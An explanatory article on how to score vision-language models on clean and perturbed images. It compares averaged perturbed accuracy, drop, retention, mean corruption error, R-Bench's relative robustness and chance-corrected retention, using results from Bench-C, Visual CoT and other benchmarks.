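# Scoring vision-language models on clean and perturbed images together

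## Clean accuracy, perturbed accuracy and the wish for one number

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and some text and returns text, or that matches images with text. Developers mostly test such models on clear pictures from curated datasets, but users send worse ones, blurred by shaky phone cameras or compressed by messaging apps. Many researchers therefore test a model twice, on the original images and again on the same images with blur, noise or some other controlled disturbance added. That gives two accuracies per model, and people who have to rank or choose models often want a single number. There are several ways to turn the two accuracies into one number, and they can rank the same models differently.

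### Test formats

In a *multiple-choice* test, the model gets an image, a question and a short list of possible answers. Because the model replies in free text, the tester needs a rule for identifying which option it chose. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tests 11 models on perturbed images, calls this rule an answer extractor and counts a reply as right if the extracted option is the correct one. The format's main advantage is that scoring is mechanical, but a model can get answers right by guessing.

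*Open question answering* provides no answer options, so a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether a reply means the same as the reference answer. *Robust-U1* (2026), a study of VLMs on damaged images, uses GPT-3.5-turbo to grade open answers and captions, checking among other things whether the reply covers every key point of the reference. The result is a mean grade rather than a share of right answers, and a different grader could give a different figure for the same replies.

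*Zero-shot classification* suits models that match images with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP. One part of the model turns the image $x$ into a vector, and another part turns each candidate label text $y$ into a vector in the same space. The prediction is the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, write this as

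$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \mathrm{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(y)).$$

"Zero-shot" means that the model had no training on this particular set of labels. Image retrieval works in much the same way, but the model ranks the items in a gallery instead of a list of labels. The usual score for retrieval is Recall@1, the share of queries for which the top-ranked item is correct, and it can be used in place of accuracy.

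### The paired test

In a paired test, only the image changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the image with a perturbed copy and keeps the question, the options and their order the same. *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a retrieval benchmark for phone photos, also keeps the gallery and its labels fixed. Pairing lets the tester attribute a change in score to the image. If the perturbed images came with different questions, a lower score might only mean that those questions were harder.

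This works only if the correct answer stays the same after the image is changed, and *perturbation* here means a change that preserves it. Mild blur normally does, but a horizontal flip may not, because it moves a cup from the left of the image to the right. Saxena and colleagues include flips in their set and score them against the original answers. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the horizontal flip lowers nine models' accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and part of that drop may come from models that correctly describe the flipped image.

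### From many conditions to two numbers

Suppose a test has $N$ questions. Question $i$ has an image $I_i$, a text $Q_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and $\hat{y}(I, Q)$ stands for the answer that the tester reads out of the model's reply. *Clean accuracy* is the share of right answers on the original images:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(I_i, Q_i) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Now let $T_{k,s}$ be perturbation $k$ at severity $s$, the strength at which the tester sets it. Accuracy under that single condition is

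$$A_{k,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(T_{k,s}(I_i), Q_i) = y_i\right]$$

and *perturbed accuracy* is the mean over all $K$ perturbations and $S$ severities:

$$P = \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S} A_{k,s}$$

Here are two invented models, with accuracies in percent at low, middle and high severity.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original images (C) | 80 | 80 |
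| Blur | 78, 72, 60 | 80, 68, 30 |
| Noise | 79, 75, 68 | 80, 80, 79 |
| Compression | 79, 77, 69 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Mean of the nine (P) | 73 | 73 |

Models A and B both have C = 80 and P = 73. Model A loses a little accuracy under every perturbation, while Model B loses almost none under noise or compression but is close to useless under heavy blur. C and P therefore leave out most of the detail even before anyone combines them into one number.

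Real benchmarks compress much more than this. Chen and colleagues test 16 retrieval models under 15 kinds of image damage at three severities, and mean Recall@1 falls from 63.2 to 57.9. That 5.3-point loss is the average of losses of 0.8 points at the lowest severity, 3.8 at the middle one and 11.2 at the highest.

The formula also assumes that every perturbation has the same number of severities, which is not always true. Saxena and colleagues use 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven on/off changes such as flips and greyscale, which makes 133 settings from 49 types. Averaging over settings gives each of the 42 corruptions three times the weight of a flip, while averaging over types weights all types equally. They average over settings for one of their summary figures and over types for another.

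### ImageNet-C and the benchmarks that followed it

The practice of testing each type of damage at several levels of severity comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. A *corruption* is a perturbation of a kind that arises without an attacker. The 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, because the same corruption can be harmless or ruinous depending on its strength. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 conditions.

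Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed public set so that researchers could not change the test to suit their method or report only the corruptions it handled well. They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to test performance on unfamiliar corruptions. Their summary figure, mean corruption error, divides a network's errors by those of a reference network before averaging. They formally define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the world. The benchmark, however, weights the 15 types equally, so frost on the lens counts as much as the more common JPEG compression.

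Hendrycks and Dietterich apply all 75 ImageNet-C conditions to the ImageNet validation images, so the design was paired from the start. Chen and colleagues mistakenly describe it as unpaired, with a new test instance for each corruption.

Researchers soon applied the pattern to models that also handle text. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (Qiu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) applied 17 image and 16 text perturbations to existing datasets and tested 12 models on five tasks, including captioning and retrieval. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) covers questions about images, with 213,000 altered pictures. Bench-C, the test set of Sui and colleagues, stays closest to the original, with 19 corruptions at five severities on 849 multiple-choice questions, or 80,655 perturbed images.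 Others use fewer severity levels, commonly three. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses two, light and heavy, for 29 image corruptions.

*ChEF* (2023), a general evaluation framework for VLMs, applies several corruptions at random severities to each sample instead of running every condition separately. This takes less compute and is perhaps closer to a bad photo, but the tester can't tell which corruption caused the errors. Koddenbrock and colleagues keep the corruptions separate and have a language model choose from a fixed list those that suit a given use, such as satellite imaging.

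The assumption that severity, the strength at which the tester applies a perturbation, predicts how much performance drops did not carry over well to VLMs. In the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues, strongly darkening the image lowers scores by 1.6 points on average, while glass blur at its lowest setting lowers them by 8.1.

### Why adversarial results need their own column

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change of limited size that someone has searched for to make a particular model fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for image classifiers, uses several size limits. One of them, for ImageNet, lets no pixel value change by more than 4/255 of its full range. A classifier counts as right on an image only if it is right for every change within the limit.

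Adversarial accuracy differs from P as defined above. P is an average over conditions that are the same for every model, while adversarial accuracy is a worst case measured on images made specifically for each model. Croce and colleagues explain that the exact value is generally infeasible to compute, so testers report how often their search found no perturbation that made the model fail, which is only an upper bound. A better search can therefore lower the reported figure even if the model stays the same, whereas an average over stored corrupted images does not change.

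A model's result on one kind of perturbation also can't replace its result on another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. The two kinds of robustness do overlap to some extent, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial perturbations also made predictions steadier under common ones.

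Pooling corruptions and adversarial perturbations is a problem in practice because the score depends on how the tester weights them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 30 ImageNet classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Their mean accuracy is 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% on adversarial ones. A hypothetical model that scores 70 under each of nine corruptions and 47 under adversarial search has a P of 67.7 if all ten conditions count equally, but 58.5 if corruptions and adversarial search each get half the weight. Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for corruptions and adversarial perturbations, which seems the right policy for VLMs too.

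### Who wants one number

A leaderboard has to put models in order, and Zhang and colleagues rank their image-to-text models by a single average over two sets of images and two perturbation intensities. The average measures how well a caption written from the perturbed image still fits the original image, rather than accuracy.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2026) report in *The RoboSense Challenge* on a contest in which VLMs answered questions about driving scenes, many of them degraded. To pick a winner, the organisers combined the results of two phases into a final score, 0.2 times the Phase 1 result plus 0.8 times the Phase 2 result. The team TQL won with 63.41 in Phase 1 and 60.40 in Phase 2, ahead of UCAS-CSU with 66.14 and 56.75. These results are not a paired C and P, because Phase 2 had a category of questions about corruption that Phase 1 lacked, but the organisers faced the same difficulty,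 since neither team was better in both phases.

Developers want one number when they compare versions of a model or fill a row in a release table. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the technical report on InternVL 2.5, gives one multiple-choice score for R-Bench, a benchmark of real-world image distortions. The score is the mean over low, middle and high severity and excludes clean accuracy. *Robust-R1* (2025), which trains a VLM to reason about image damage, combines three task types into one "Overall" figure. For the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that figure is 0.4845, the plain mean of nine entries, some of which are multiple-choice accuracies and the rest grades for open answers and captions. Between low and high severity, multiple-choice accuracy falls from 0.641 to 0.573, while the grade for open answers goes from 0.487 to 0.490.

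The same table compares the base model with a version trained without the reasoning step. That version scores 0.4471 overall, below the base model, so anyone choosing by overall score would keep the base model. But on multiple choice, the version trained without the reasoning step leads at low severity, 0.659 to 0.641, and falls behind only as severity increases.

Buyers are in a harder position because they bear the consequences of a wrong choice. Bunzel, writing about image classifiers, points out that losing two points of clean accuracy may be acceptable in exchange for protection, while losing ten may make the model unusable. Bunzel therefore reports the losses and gains from robustness side by side rather than combining them into one number, calling the trade-off "inherently two-dimensional".

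A plain average of 70 can come from C = 80 and P = 60, or from C = 72 and P = 68. A company that reads flatbed scans should probably prefer the first model, and one that reads photos from delivery vans the second. When the average rises from one release to the next, readers can't tell from it whether C or P improved. Reporting P alone also hides differences between models. In the data of Chen and colleagues, the retrieval models SigLIP-SO400M and GME-2B are nearly tied over the image corruptions, averaging 59.8 and 59.9, but SigLIP leads by 67.0 to 61.8 on clean photos.

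### Plotting C against P

The alternative to a single number is to plot each model as a point, with clean accuracy C on the horizontal axis and perturbed accuracy P on the vertical axis. A model that loses no accuracy on perturbed images lies on the diagonal P = C, and the further a point is below that line, the more accuracy the model loses.

If one model on this plot is at least as good as another on both axes and better on one, it ranks higher under any score that rises whenever C or P rises. The models that no other model beats in this way form the *Pareto front*, so the highest-scoring model under any such score is always on it.

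Sui and colleagues give clean accuracy and the average change under corruption for 13 VLMs, from which P follows. These are the seven with the highest clean accuracy, in percent:

| Model | C | P |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 55.2 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 53.4 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.4 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 59.4 | 50.5 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| Molmo | 56.5 | 49.3 |
| Idefics3 | 56.1 | 46.7 |

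Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so it is the only model on the Pareto front. Kimi-VL beats all the remaining models on both, so it ranks second. Third place depends on how much weight each accuracy gets, because Phi-4 is ahead of SAIL-VL on clean images but behind it on corrupted ones.

It may also depend on chance. With 849 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is about 1.7 points. P is not much more precise, even though it is computed from 80,655 images, because those are 95 versions of the same 849 questions. Sui and colleagues also picked questions whose answers tend to change under corruption, so the losses are larger than an ordinary test set would show.

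All of this holds for scores that reward both clean and perturbed accuracy. Many published robustness measures instead use only the drop from one to the other. Ranking by that drop puts Qwen2.5-VL last of the thirteen models because it loses the most, 11.5 points, even though it has the highest accuracy on both kinds of image.

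## Drops and ratios: how much accuracy a model keeps

The simplest way to express what a model loses on perturbed images is to subtract. The *drop* is $C - P$, in percentage points. *Retention* divides instead:

$$R = \frac{P}{C}$$

A model that goes from 80% on clean images to 60% on perturbed ones has a drop of 20 points and a retention of 0.75. Some papers report the lost share rather than the kept one and call it the *performance drop rate* (PDR):

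$$\mathrm{PDR} = \frac{C - P}{C} = 1 - R$$

In this case, PDR is 25%. PDR always ranks models in the same order as retention, but the drop may not. A second model that goes from 40% to 28% has a smaller drop, 12 points, but also lower retention, 0.70. "Accuracy fell by 20%" could mean a drop of 20 points or a PDR of 20%, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

P includes questions that the model got wrong on the clean image and right on the perturbed one. These gains offset some of the losses, so retention can be higher than the share of originally right answers that stay right.

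### The most accurate model in last place

Sui and colleagues report retention for the 13 VLMs they tested on Bench-C. Six of them are enough to show the problem (C, P and drop in percent or points):

| Model | C | P | Drop | Retention | Rank by retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-VLM | 44.1 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 0.909 | 1 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5 | 41.6 | 4.9 | 0.894 | 2 |
| SAIL-VL-1.6 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 6.3 | 0.892 | 3 |
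| Emu3-Chat | 35.2 | 31.1 | 4.1 | 0.884 | 4 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 53.4 | 9.6 | 0.848 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 0.828 | 13 |

Qwen2.5-VL ranks last by both drop and retention, and Falcon2 ranks first by both. Yet Qwen2.5-VL is 15 points more accurate than Falcon2 on corrupted images. Emu3-Chat has the lowest accuracy of all 13 models on both clean and corrupted images, but it ranks second by drop and fourth by retention.

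### Does dividing by C make the comparison fair?

The argument for retention is that the other two measures depend too much on a model's clean accuracy. P mixes general ability with stability, so a very capable model can have a high P even if corruption hurts it badly. The drop favors weaker models, because a model with C = 35 can't lose more than 35 points, while one with C = 70 can lose twice that. Retention divides P by C, so a model that loses a tenth of its accuracy gets 0.9 whether it started at 35 or 70.

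The Bench-C results partly support this. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and the size of the drop is 0.86, so ranking by smallest drop comes close to ranking the models from weakest to strongest. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and retention is −0.59, so dividing by C reduces the advantage of weak models but doesn't remove it.

One reason is that a model which ignores the image and guesses at random has a retention of about 1. *ChEF* therefore compares only the accuracy above random guessing before and after corruption.

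Even without guessing, retention can favor the weaker model, because strong and weak models get different questions right. Suppose a test has 40 easy questions and 30 hard ones that depend on fine detail, and that a model able to answer them on clean images still gets 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right after corruption. The weak model can answer only the easy questions, so it goes from 40 right answers to 36, a retention of 0.90. The strong model can answer both kinds and goes from 70 to 57, a retention of 0.81. It does as well as the weak model on the easy questions, and its retention is lower only because it can also answer the hard ones.

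Retention also falls if a developer improves C and leaves P unchanged. For example, a model that learns to read small print in sharp photos, but still can't read it in blurred ones, gets a lower retention score. Making a model worse on clean images raises its retention if P stays the same.

If two models have the same C, retention ranks them exactly as P does. If their C differs, the difference affects the ratio. Retention therefore seems more useful for diagnosis than for ranking. When it is low, the model fails on bad images for many questions it can answer on clean ones, so a developer might help it by training on corrupted images or repairing them first.

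### Dividing by a reference model's errors

*Mean corruption error* (mCE), the summary figure of Hendrycks and Dietterich, has another model's result as the divisor instead of the model's own. With $E_{k,s} = 1 - A_{k,s}$ as a model's error rate and $E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{k,s}$ as the reference model's, the formula is

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}}{\sum_{s} E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{k,s}}$$

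Lower scores are better, and the reference itself scores 1, usually reported as 100 percent. Comparing a model with a reference is meant to adjust for difficulty, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the reference, but write that "any baseline will do".

The choice of reference can change the ranking, though. Here are two invented models and two possible references, with error rates in percent:

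| | Noise | Blur | mCE with reference 1 | mCE with reference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 30 | 45 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Reference 1 | 40 | 90 | 1 | |
| Reference 2 | 80 | 60 | | 1 |

With reference 1, model A's ratios are 20/40 and 60/90, which average 0.58, and model A wins. With reference 2, its ratios are 20/80 and 60/60, and model B wins. Dividing by the reference's error gives more weight to corruptions that the reference handles well. Reference 1 is good at noise, so errors under noise count more.

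Something similar probably happens with AlexNet and JPEG compression. VGG-11, a later network, has a clean error of 31.0% against AlexNet's 43.5%, but the two tie under JPEG compression. AlexNet seems to handle JPEG unusually well for its overall performance, which gives JPEG more weight than most other corruptions. SqueezeNet has a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet but an mCE of 104.4, and JPEG alone accounts for about half of the excess over 100.

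Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that mCE becomes the plain average error if the reference has 100% error on every corruption. This avoids the hidden weights. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average next to mCE and states whose AlexNet figures it used, because research groups had prepared the test images in slightly different ways. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) leaves the choice of reference open by writing the formula with an unnamed baseline. Zhang and colleagues divide each model's score by the best score on that corruption. With averages of such ratios, adding a new model to the comparison can change the order of two old ones.

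Hendrycks and Dietterich also wanted to measure the decline itself, and for that they subtract each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s} \left(E_{k,s} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \left(E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{k,s} - E^{\mathrm{ref}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}$$

Because error is one minus accuracy, the numerator is the model's accuracy drop under corruption $k$, summed over severities, and the denominator is the same sum for the reference model. mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, a much stronger network, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness across these generations of classifiers. Most of the gain under corruption came from better accuracy in general.

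Relative mCE can be badly misleading when the reference model loses almost no accuracy, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Koddenbrock and colleagues apply both measures to models that match images with text, using a version of CLIP as the reference. On cropped images from driving scenes, ALIGN has a clean accuracy of 0.86 against CLIP's 0.74, and its mCE of 1.05 means it makes about as many errors as CLIP under corruption. Its relative mCE is 10.39. On facial expressions, ALIGN's mCE is 1.20 and its relative mCE is 14.78. A reader who saw only the relative mCE would think ALIGN's accuracy had collapsed. If the reference improves under a corruption, the denominator becomes negative, and a model gets a better score for losing accuracy under that corruption.

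Relative mCE also favours weak models, as retention does. In another test by Koddenbrock and colleagues, models classify medical images into eight kinds, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. CLIP has a clean accuracy of 0.97 and SigLIP 0.59. SigLIP's mCE is 3.42, so on average it makes more than three times as many errors as CLIP under corruption. Yet its relative mCE is 0.99, marginally better than CLIP's 1.00. Koddenbrock and colleagues count the medical images among the areas where SigLIP "surpasses" CLIP on this measure. The arithmetic is correct, but it is not a good reason to choose SigLIP for this task.

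### Several measures called "relative robustness"

Many VLM papers call retention *relative robustness*. Sui and colleagues do so and cite R-Bench for it, but R-Bench defines the term differently. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *R-Bench*, tested 20 VLMs on 33 corruptions at three strengths. For some of the corruptions they photographed the same scene twice, for example with and without something blocking the lens, instead of editing the picture. They score each model in two ways. *Absolute robustness* compares the answer on the damaged image with the correct answer, so for multiple choice it is P. *Relative robustness* is a product:

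$$R_r = \mathrm{Score}(\text{correct answer},\ \text{clean answer}) \times \mathrm{Score}(\text{clean answer},\ \text{perturbed answer})$$

In their example, the correct description of the weather is "clear", and the model answers "sunny" on the clean image and "rainy" on the damaged one. The first comparison scores 0.8 and the second 0.4, so their product is 0.32. With multiple choice, where each comparison is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only if the model is right both times. A model therefore gets no credit for being consistently wrong, and a low clean score lowers the result.

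These are the overall scores of some of the models, averaged over multiple choice, open questions and captions:

| Model | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.491 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.539 | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.538 | 0.425 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.531 | 0.436 |
| Monkey | 0.475 | 0.388 |
| VisualGLM | 0.420 | 0.260 |

GPT-4o leads the models on both absolute and relative score, though people who answered the same questions reached an absolute score of about 0.67. VisualGLM is last on both, but its last place would be less certain if the models were ranked by retention. The order of the models between them changes, and mPLUG-Owl3 rises from eleventh by absolute score to third by relative score. Most of its advantage over Qwen2-VL in relative score comes from the open questions, where the two models have almost the same absolute score (0.577 and 0.576) but relative scores of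 0.502 and 0.392.

The multiple-choice results also give an idea of how many right answers under corruption are new. At high strength, Qwen2-VL's absolute score is 57.3% and its relative score is 52.4%. The 4.9-point difference comes from questions that the model got wrong on the clean image but right on the corrupted one, and retention would count those answers as kept.

Li and colleagues rank the models by the average of the two scores. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Robust-U1*, so both meanings of "relative robustness" appear in current papers. Taori and colleagues (2020) use the term in a third sense in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, an older paper on image classifiers. There it means the points of accuracy on shifted images that a training method adds compared with the same model without it. That formula doesn't include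 clean accuracy, unlike effective robustness, which measures accuracy on shifted images above what a model's clean accuracy predicts.

### Visual chain of thought: a larger loss from a higher start

A good test of these measures is a method that raises both C and the drop. In *visual chain of thought* (Visual CoT), a VLM first marks the region of the image that matters for the question, crops it, and then answers from the crop and the full image together. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with answering directly, using two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7b and VisCoT-7b-224, on four datasets. The perturbations were eight corruptions from ImageNet-C and four kinds of adversarial perturbation, each at five severities, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Counting each combination of model, dataset and perturbation type once gives 96 comparisons.

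Visual CoT had the higher PDR in 70 of the 96, with an average of 26.3% against 18.6% for direct answers. It also had the higher perturbed accuracy in 79 of the 96. So the reasoning models lose more and usually still give more right answers on bad images. Averaging the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report, over both VLMs and all twelve perturbations, gives this:

| Dataset | Direct: C | P | Retention | Visual CoT: C | P | Retention |
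|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 58.0 | 61.0 | 1.05 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 0.91 |
| Scanned receipts (SROIE) | 9.5 | 6.0 | 0.63 | 33.9 | 21.6 | 0.64 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 14.3 | 10.4 | 0.73 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 0.74 |
| Photos containing text (TextCaps) | 54.0 | 43.7 | 0.81 | 64.8 | 44.9 | 0.69 |
| All four | 33.9 | 30.3 | 0.89 | 49.6 | 38.3 | 0.77 |

Visual CoT's lead shrinks from 15.7 points on clean images to 8.0 on perturbed ones. The adversarial perturbations account for a good part of this decrease and are better considered separately. The lead is 9.4 points under the eight corruptions alone and 5.1 under the adversarial perturbations.

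The table also suggests that the "more fragile" in the title doesn't apply to every kind of image. The two methods have practically the same retention on receipts and documents, and the whole difference comes from the bird images and the photos containing text. Xu and colleagues attribute the fragility to the extra step, since a perturbed image can lead the model to crop the wrong region. In support of this, they found that accuracy falls more when the marked region moves further from the correct one. Adding a separate object detector to supply more crops raised accuracy by 6% on average.

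P is the more useful figure for choosing between the methods. On TextCaps, Visual CoT adds almost 11 points on clean images but only about one on perturbed ones, so the extra computation may not be justified if most photos are bad. On receipts, it more than triples accuracy even after perturbation. Retention for direct answering ranges from 0.63 to 1.05 across the four datasets, so multiplying the ratio from one benchmark by the clean accuracy on another task won't reliably estimate perturbed accuracy on that task.

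### Averaging ratios

Within one dataset, it makes no difference whether a tester averages the retention of each condition or divides the average P by C, because every condition has the same C. Across datasets it does. With $J$ datasets of equal weight, the ratio of the means is

$$\frac{\sum_{j} P_j}{\sum_{j} C_j} = \sum_{j}\frac{C_j}{\sum_{i} C_i}\,R_j,$$

which is an average of the retentions weighted by clean accuracy. The mean of the ratios, $\frac{1}{J}\sum_j R_j$, weights them all equally.

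For direct answering in the table above, receipts have a quarter of the weight in the mean of the ratios but only 7% in the ratio of the means, because the models get so few receipts right even on clean images. The reported accuracies give a mean of the individual PDRs of 19.4% for direct answers and 25.5% for Visual CoT, close to the averages that Xu and colleagues give. The ratio of the means is about 11% for direct answers and 23% for Visual CoT. The gap between the methods is therefore 6 points by the first calculation and 12 by the second.

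The ratio of the means seems safer when some clean accuracies are very low. LLaVA-1.5-7b gets 9% of the receipts right when it answers directly, so a change of one percentage point moves its PDR by 11 points. Under elastic distortion, which warps the image, its accuracy rises from 9% to 17%. Its retention is then 1.89 and its PDR is −88.9%, so this one result cancels several serious losses in a plain average.

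### Capping retention at 1

To prevent this, a tester can *cap* retention at 1 by using $\min(P/C,\ 1)$, so that a gain counts the same as no change. The argument for capping is that distorting an image rarely helps a model understand it, and a lucky gain under one condition shouldn't make up for a failure under another.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, perturbed accuracy is higher than clean accuracy in 26 of 96 results for direct answering and 7 of 96 for Visual CoT. Capping each result raises the average PDR from 19.4% to 22.8% for direct answering, but only from 25.5% to 26.1% for Visual CoT. This roughly halves the gap between the two methods.

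Many of those gains are probably noise. All the accuracies on the bird dataset are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 questions, so a rise from 58% to 64% would be three more correct answers. But capping retention at 1 removes chance gains while keeping chance losses. A model that perturbation doesn't affect might score 1.05 under one condition and 0.95 under another by chance. Its uncapped average is 1, as it should be, but its capped average is 0.975. This penalty is larger on smaller tests. Capping the average over all conditions, rather than each condition, reduces the problem but lets gains offset losses again, so a paper that caps retention needs to state at which step.

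## Guessing and language cues: correcting for accuracy that does not come from the image

A model that can't make out anything in an image still gets some questions right. If every question has four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy, and hints in the wording can raise accuracy well above that. Perturbing the image doesn't remove these correct answers, so they raise retention, most of all for weak models.

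If a corruption is so heavy that a model has to guess every time, the model's perturbed accuracy equals the *chance accuracy* $g$, the accuracy expected from random guessing, and its retention is $g/C$. With $g$ = 25%, retention is 0.71 for a model with a clean accuracy of 35% and 0.37 for a model with a clean accuracy of 67%, although neither model is still getting anything from the images.

### Subtracting chance accuracy

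The usual remedy is *chance-corrected retention*, which compares only the accuracy above chance:

$$R_g = \frac{P - g}{C - g}$$

The corrected ratio $R_g = (P - g)/(C - g)$, where $C$ and $P$ are accuracy on clean and perturbed images and $g$ is chance accuracy, equals 1 if a model loses no accuracy under perturbation and 0 if it falls to chance. If a model can answer a share $a$ of the questions on clean images and guesses the rest, then $C = a + (1-a)g$, so $C - g = a(1-g)$. If it can answer a share $b$ on perturbed images, then likewise $P - g = b(1-g)$, and $R_g = b/a$. This is the share of the model's real ability that remains under perturbation, provided that all the other answers are blind guesses.

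*ChEF* was an early use of this formula for VLMs, under the name Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice. These are some of its results on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with a chance accuracy of 35.8%:

| Model | C | P | Retention | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 34.6 | 35.5 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA | 46.6 | 43.5 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-Adapter-v2 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
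| Shikra | 45.2 | 39.2 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The test corrupted the text as well as the image, so not all of the loss is visual. Shikra's accuracy drops by only six points, but it started only nine points above chance. The formula breaks down for Kosmos-2, whose accuracy is below chance both before and after corruption, because it divides one negative number by another and gives a plausible score of 0.27. *ChEF* marks this result as meaningless, and a tester should do the same for any model whose clean accuracy isn't clearly above $g$.

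On Bench-C, Emu3-Chat has higher plain retention than Qwen2.5-VL (0.884 versus 0.828), but the correction reverses their order. With $g$ = 0.25, Emu3-Chat keeps 6.1 of its 10.2 points above chance, or 0.60, and Qwen2.5-VL keeps 30.2 of 41.7, or 0.72. Among all 13 models, Emu3-Chat falls from fourth place to last, Qwen2.5-VL rises from last to the middle, and SAIL-VL-1.6 replaces Falcon2 in first place.

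But $g$ = 0.25 is an assumption. Sui and colleagues drew their questions from six benchmarks, and the number of options varies, so the right value is the average of $1/K_i$, where $K_i$ is the number of options for question $i$. The two models tie at a $g$ of about 0.18, so Qwen2.5-VL is ahead if questions have four or five options and Emu3-Chat is ahead if they have six or more. For MMBench, one of the six sources, *ChEF* puts chance at 27.6%, above the 25% that four options per question would give. At that value the gap widens to 0.46 against 0.71. Benchmark developers could settle the matter by publishing the exact chance accuracy.

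Sui and colleagues' method of selecting questions may also increase guessing. They ran three small VLMs on 4,000 candidate questions and kept only those on which each model changed its answer at least once as severity varied. This removes many questions that a model can answer from the text alone, since those answers rarely change. But a model that is guessing also changes its answer easily, so the filter probably keeps questions that are too hard.

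Another approach is to make guesses less likely to succeed, instead of subtracting chance accuracy from the score. MMBench's stricter scoring mode, CircularEval, repeats each question with the options in a different order and requires a right answer every time. With four options and four orders, a random guesser passes 0.4% of questions. In *ChEF*'s clean tests, Kosmos-2's accuracy falls from 32.8% to 1.2% under this rule, and LLaVA's from 43.1% to 10.2%. The drawback is that CircularEval also penalises a model for favouring a particular letter, a bias unrelated to the image.

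### Damping the score near chance

Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *LR0.FM* with models that match images with text. They tested 66 versions of these models on 15 classification datasets, with images shrunk to as little as 16 by 16 pixels. Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of labels, so it ranges from 10% with ten labels to 0.1% with a thousand.

Their example is a version of the model ALBEF that has to name aircraft types. It gets 2.7% right at full resolution and 1% at 16 by 16 pixels, which is exactly chance. Its retention is still 37%, among the highest in the comparison. Pathak and colleagues considered counting only the images that a model gets right at full resolution, but judged that tracking every prediction might not be practical for datasets with millions of images. They multiply retention by a damping factor instead:

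$$\Gamma = \frac{P}{C}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha (C-g)^2}\right), \qquad \alpha = 200$$

Accuracies are fractions here, not percentages. For ALBEF, $C - g$ is 0.017 and the factor is 0.056, so the score falls from 37% to about 2%. The factor rises quickly with clean accuracy, from 0.39 at five percentage points above chance to 0.86 at ten and 0.99 at fifteen, so it barely reduces retention for models that do reasonably well on clean images.

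The constant $\alpha$ sets how far above chance the damping reaches. Pathak and colleagues chose 200 as a middle value between 100 and 500. The choice matters for models that score near chance. At ten points above chance, the factor is 0.63 with $\alpha$ = 100 and 0.99 with $\alpha$ = 500.

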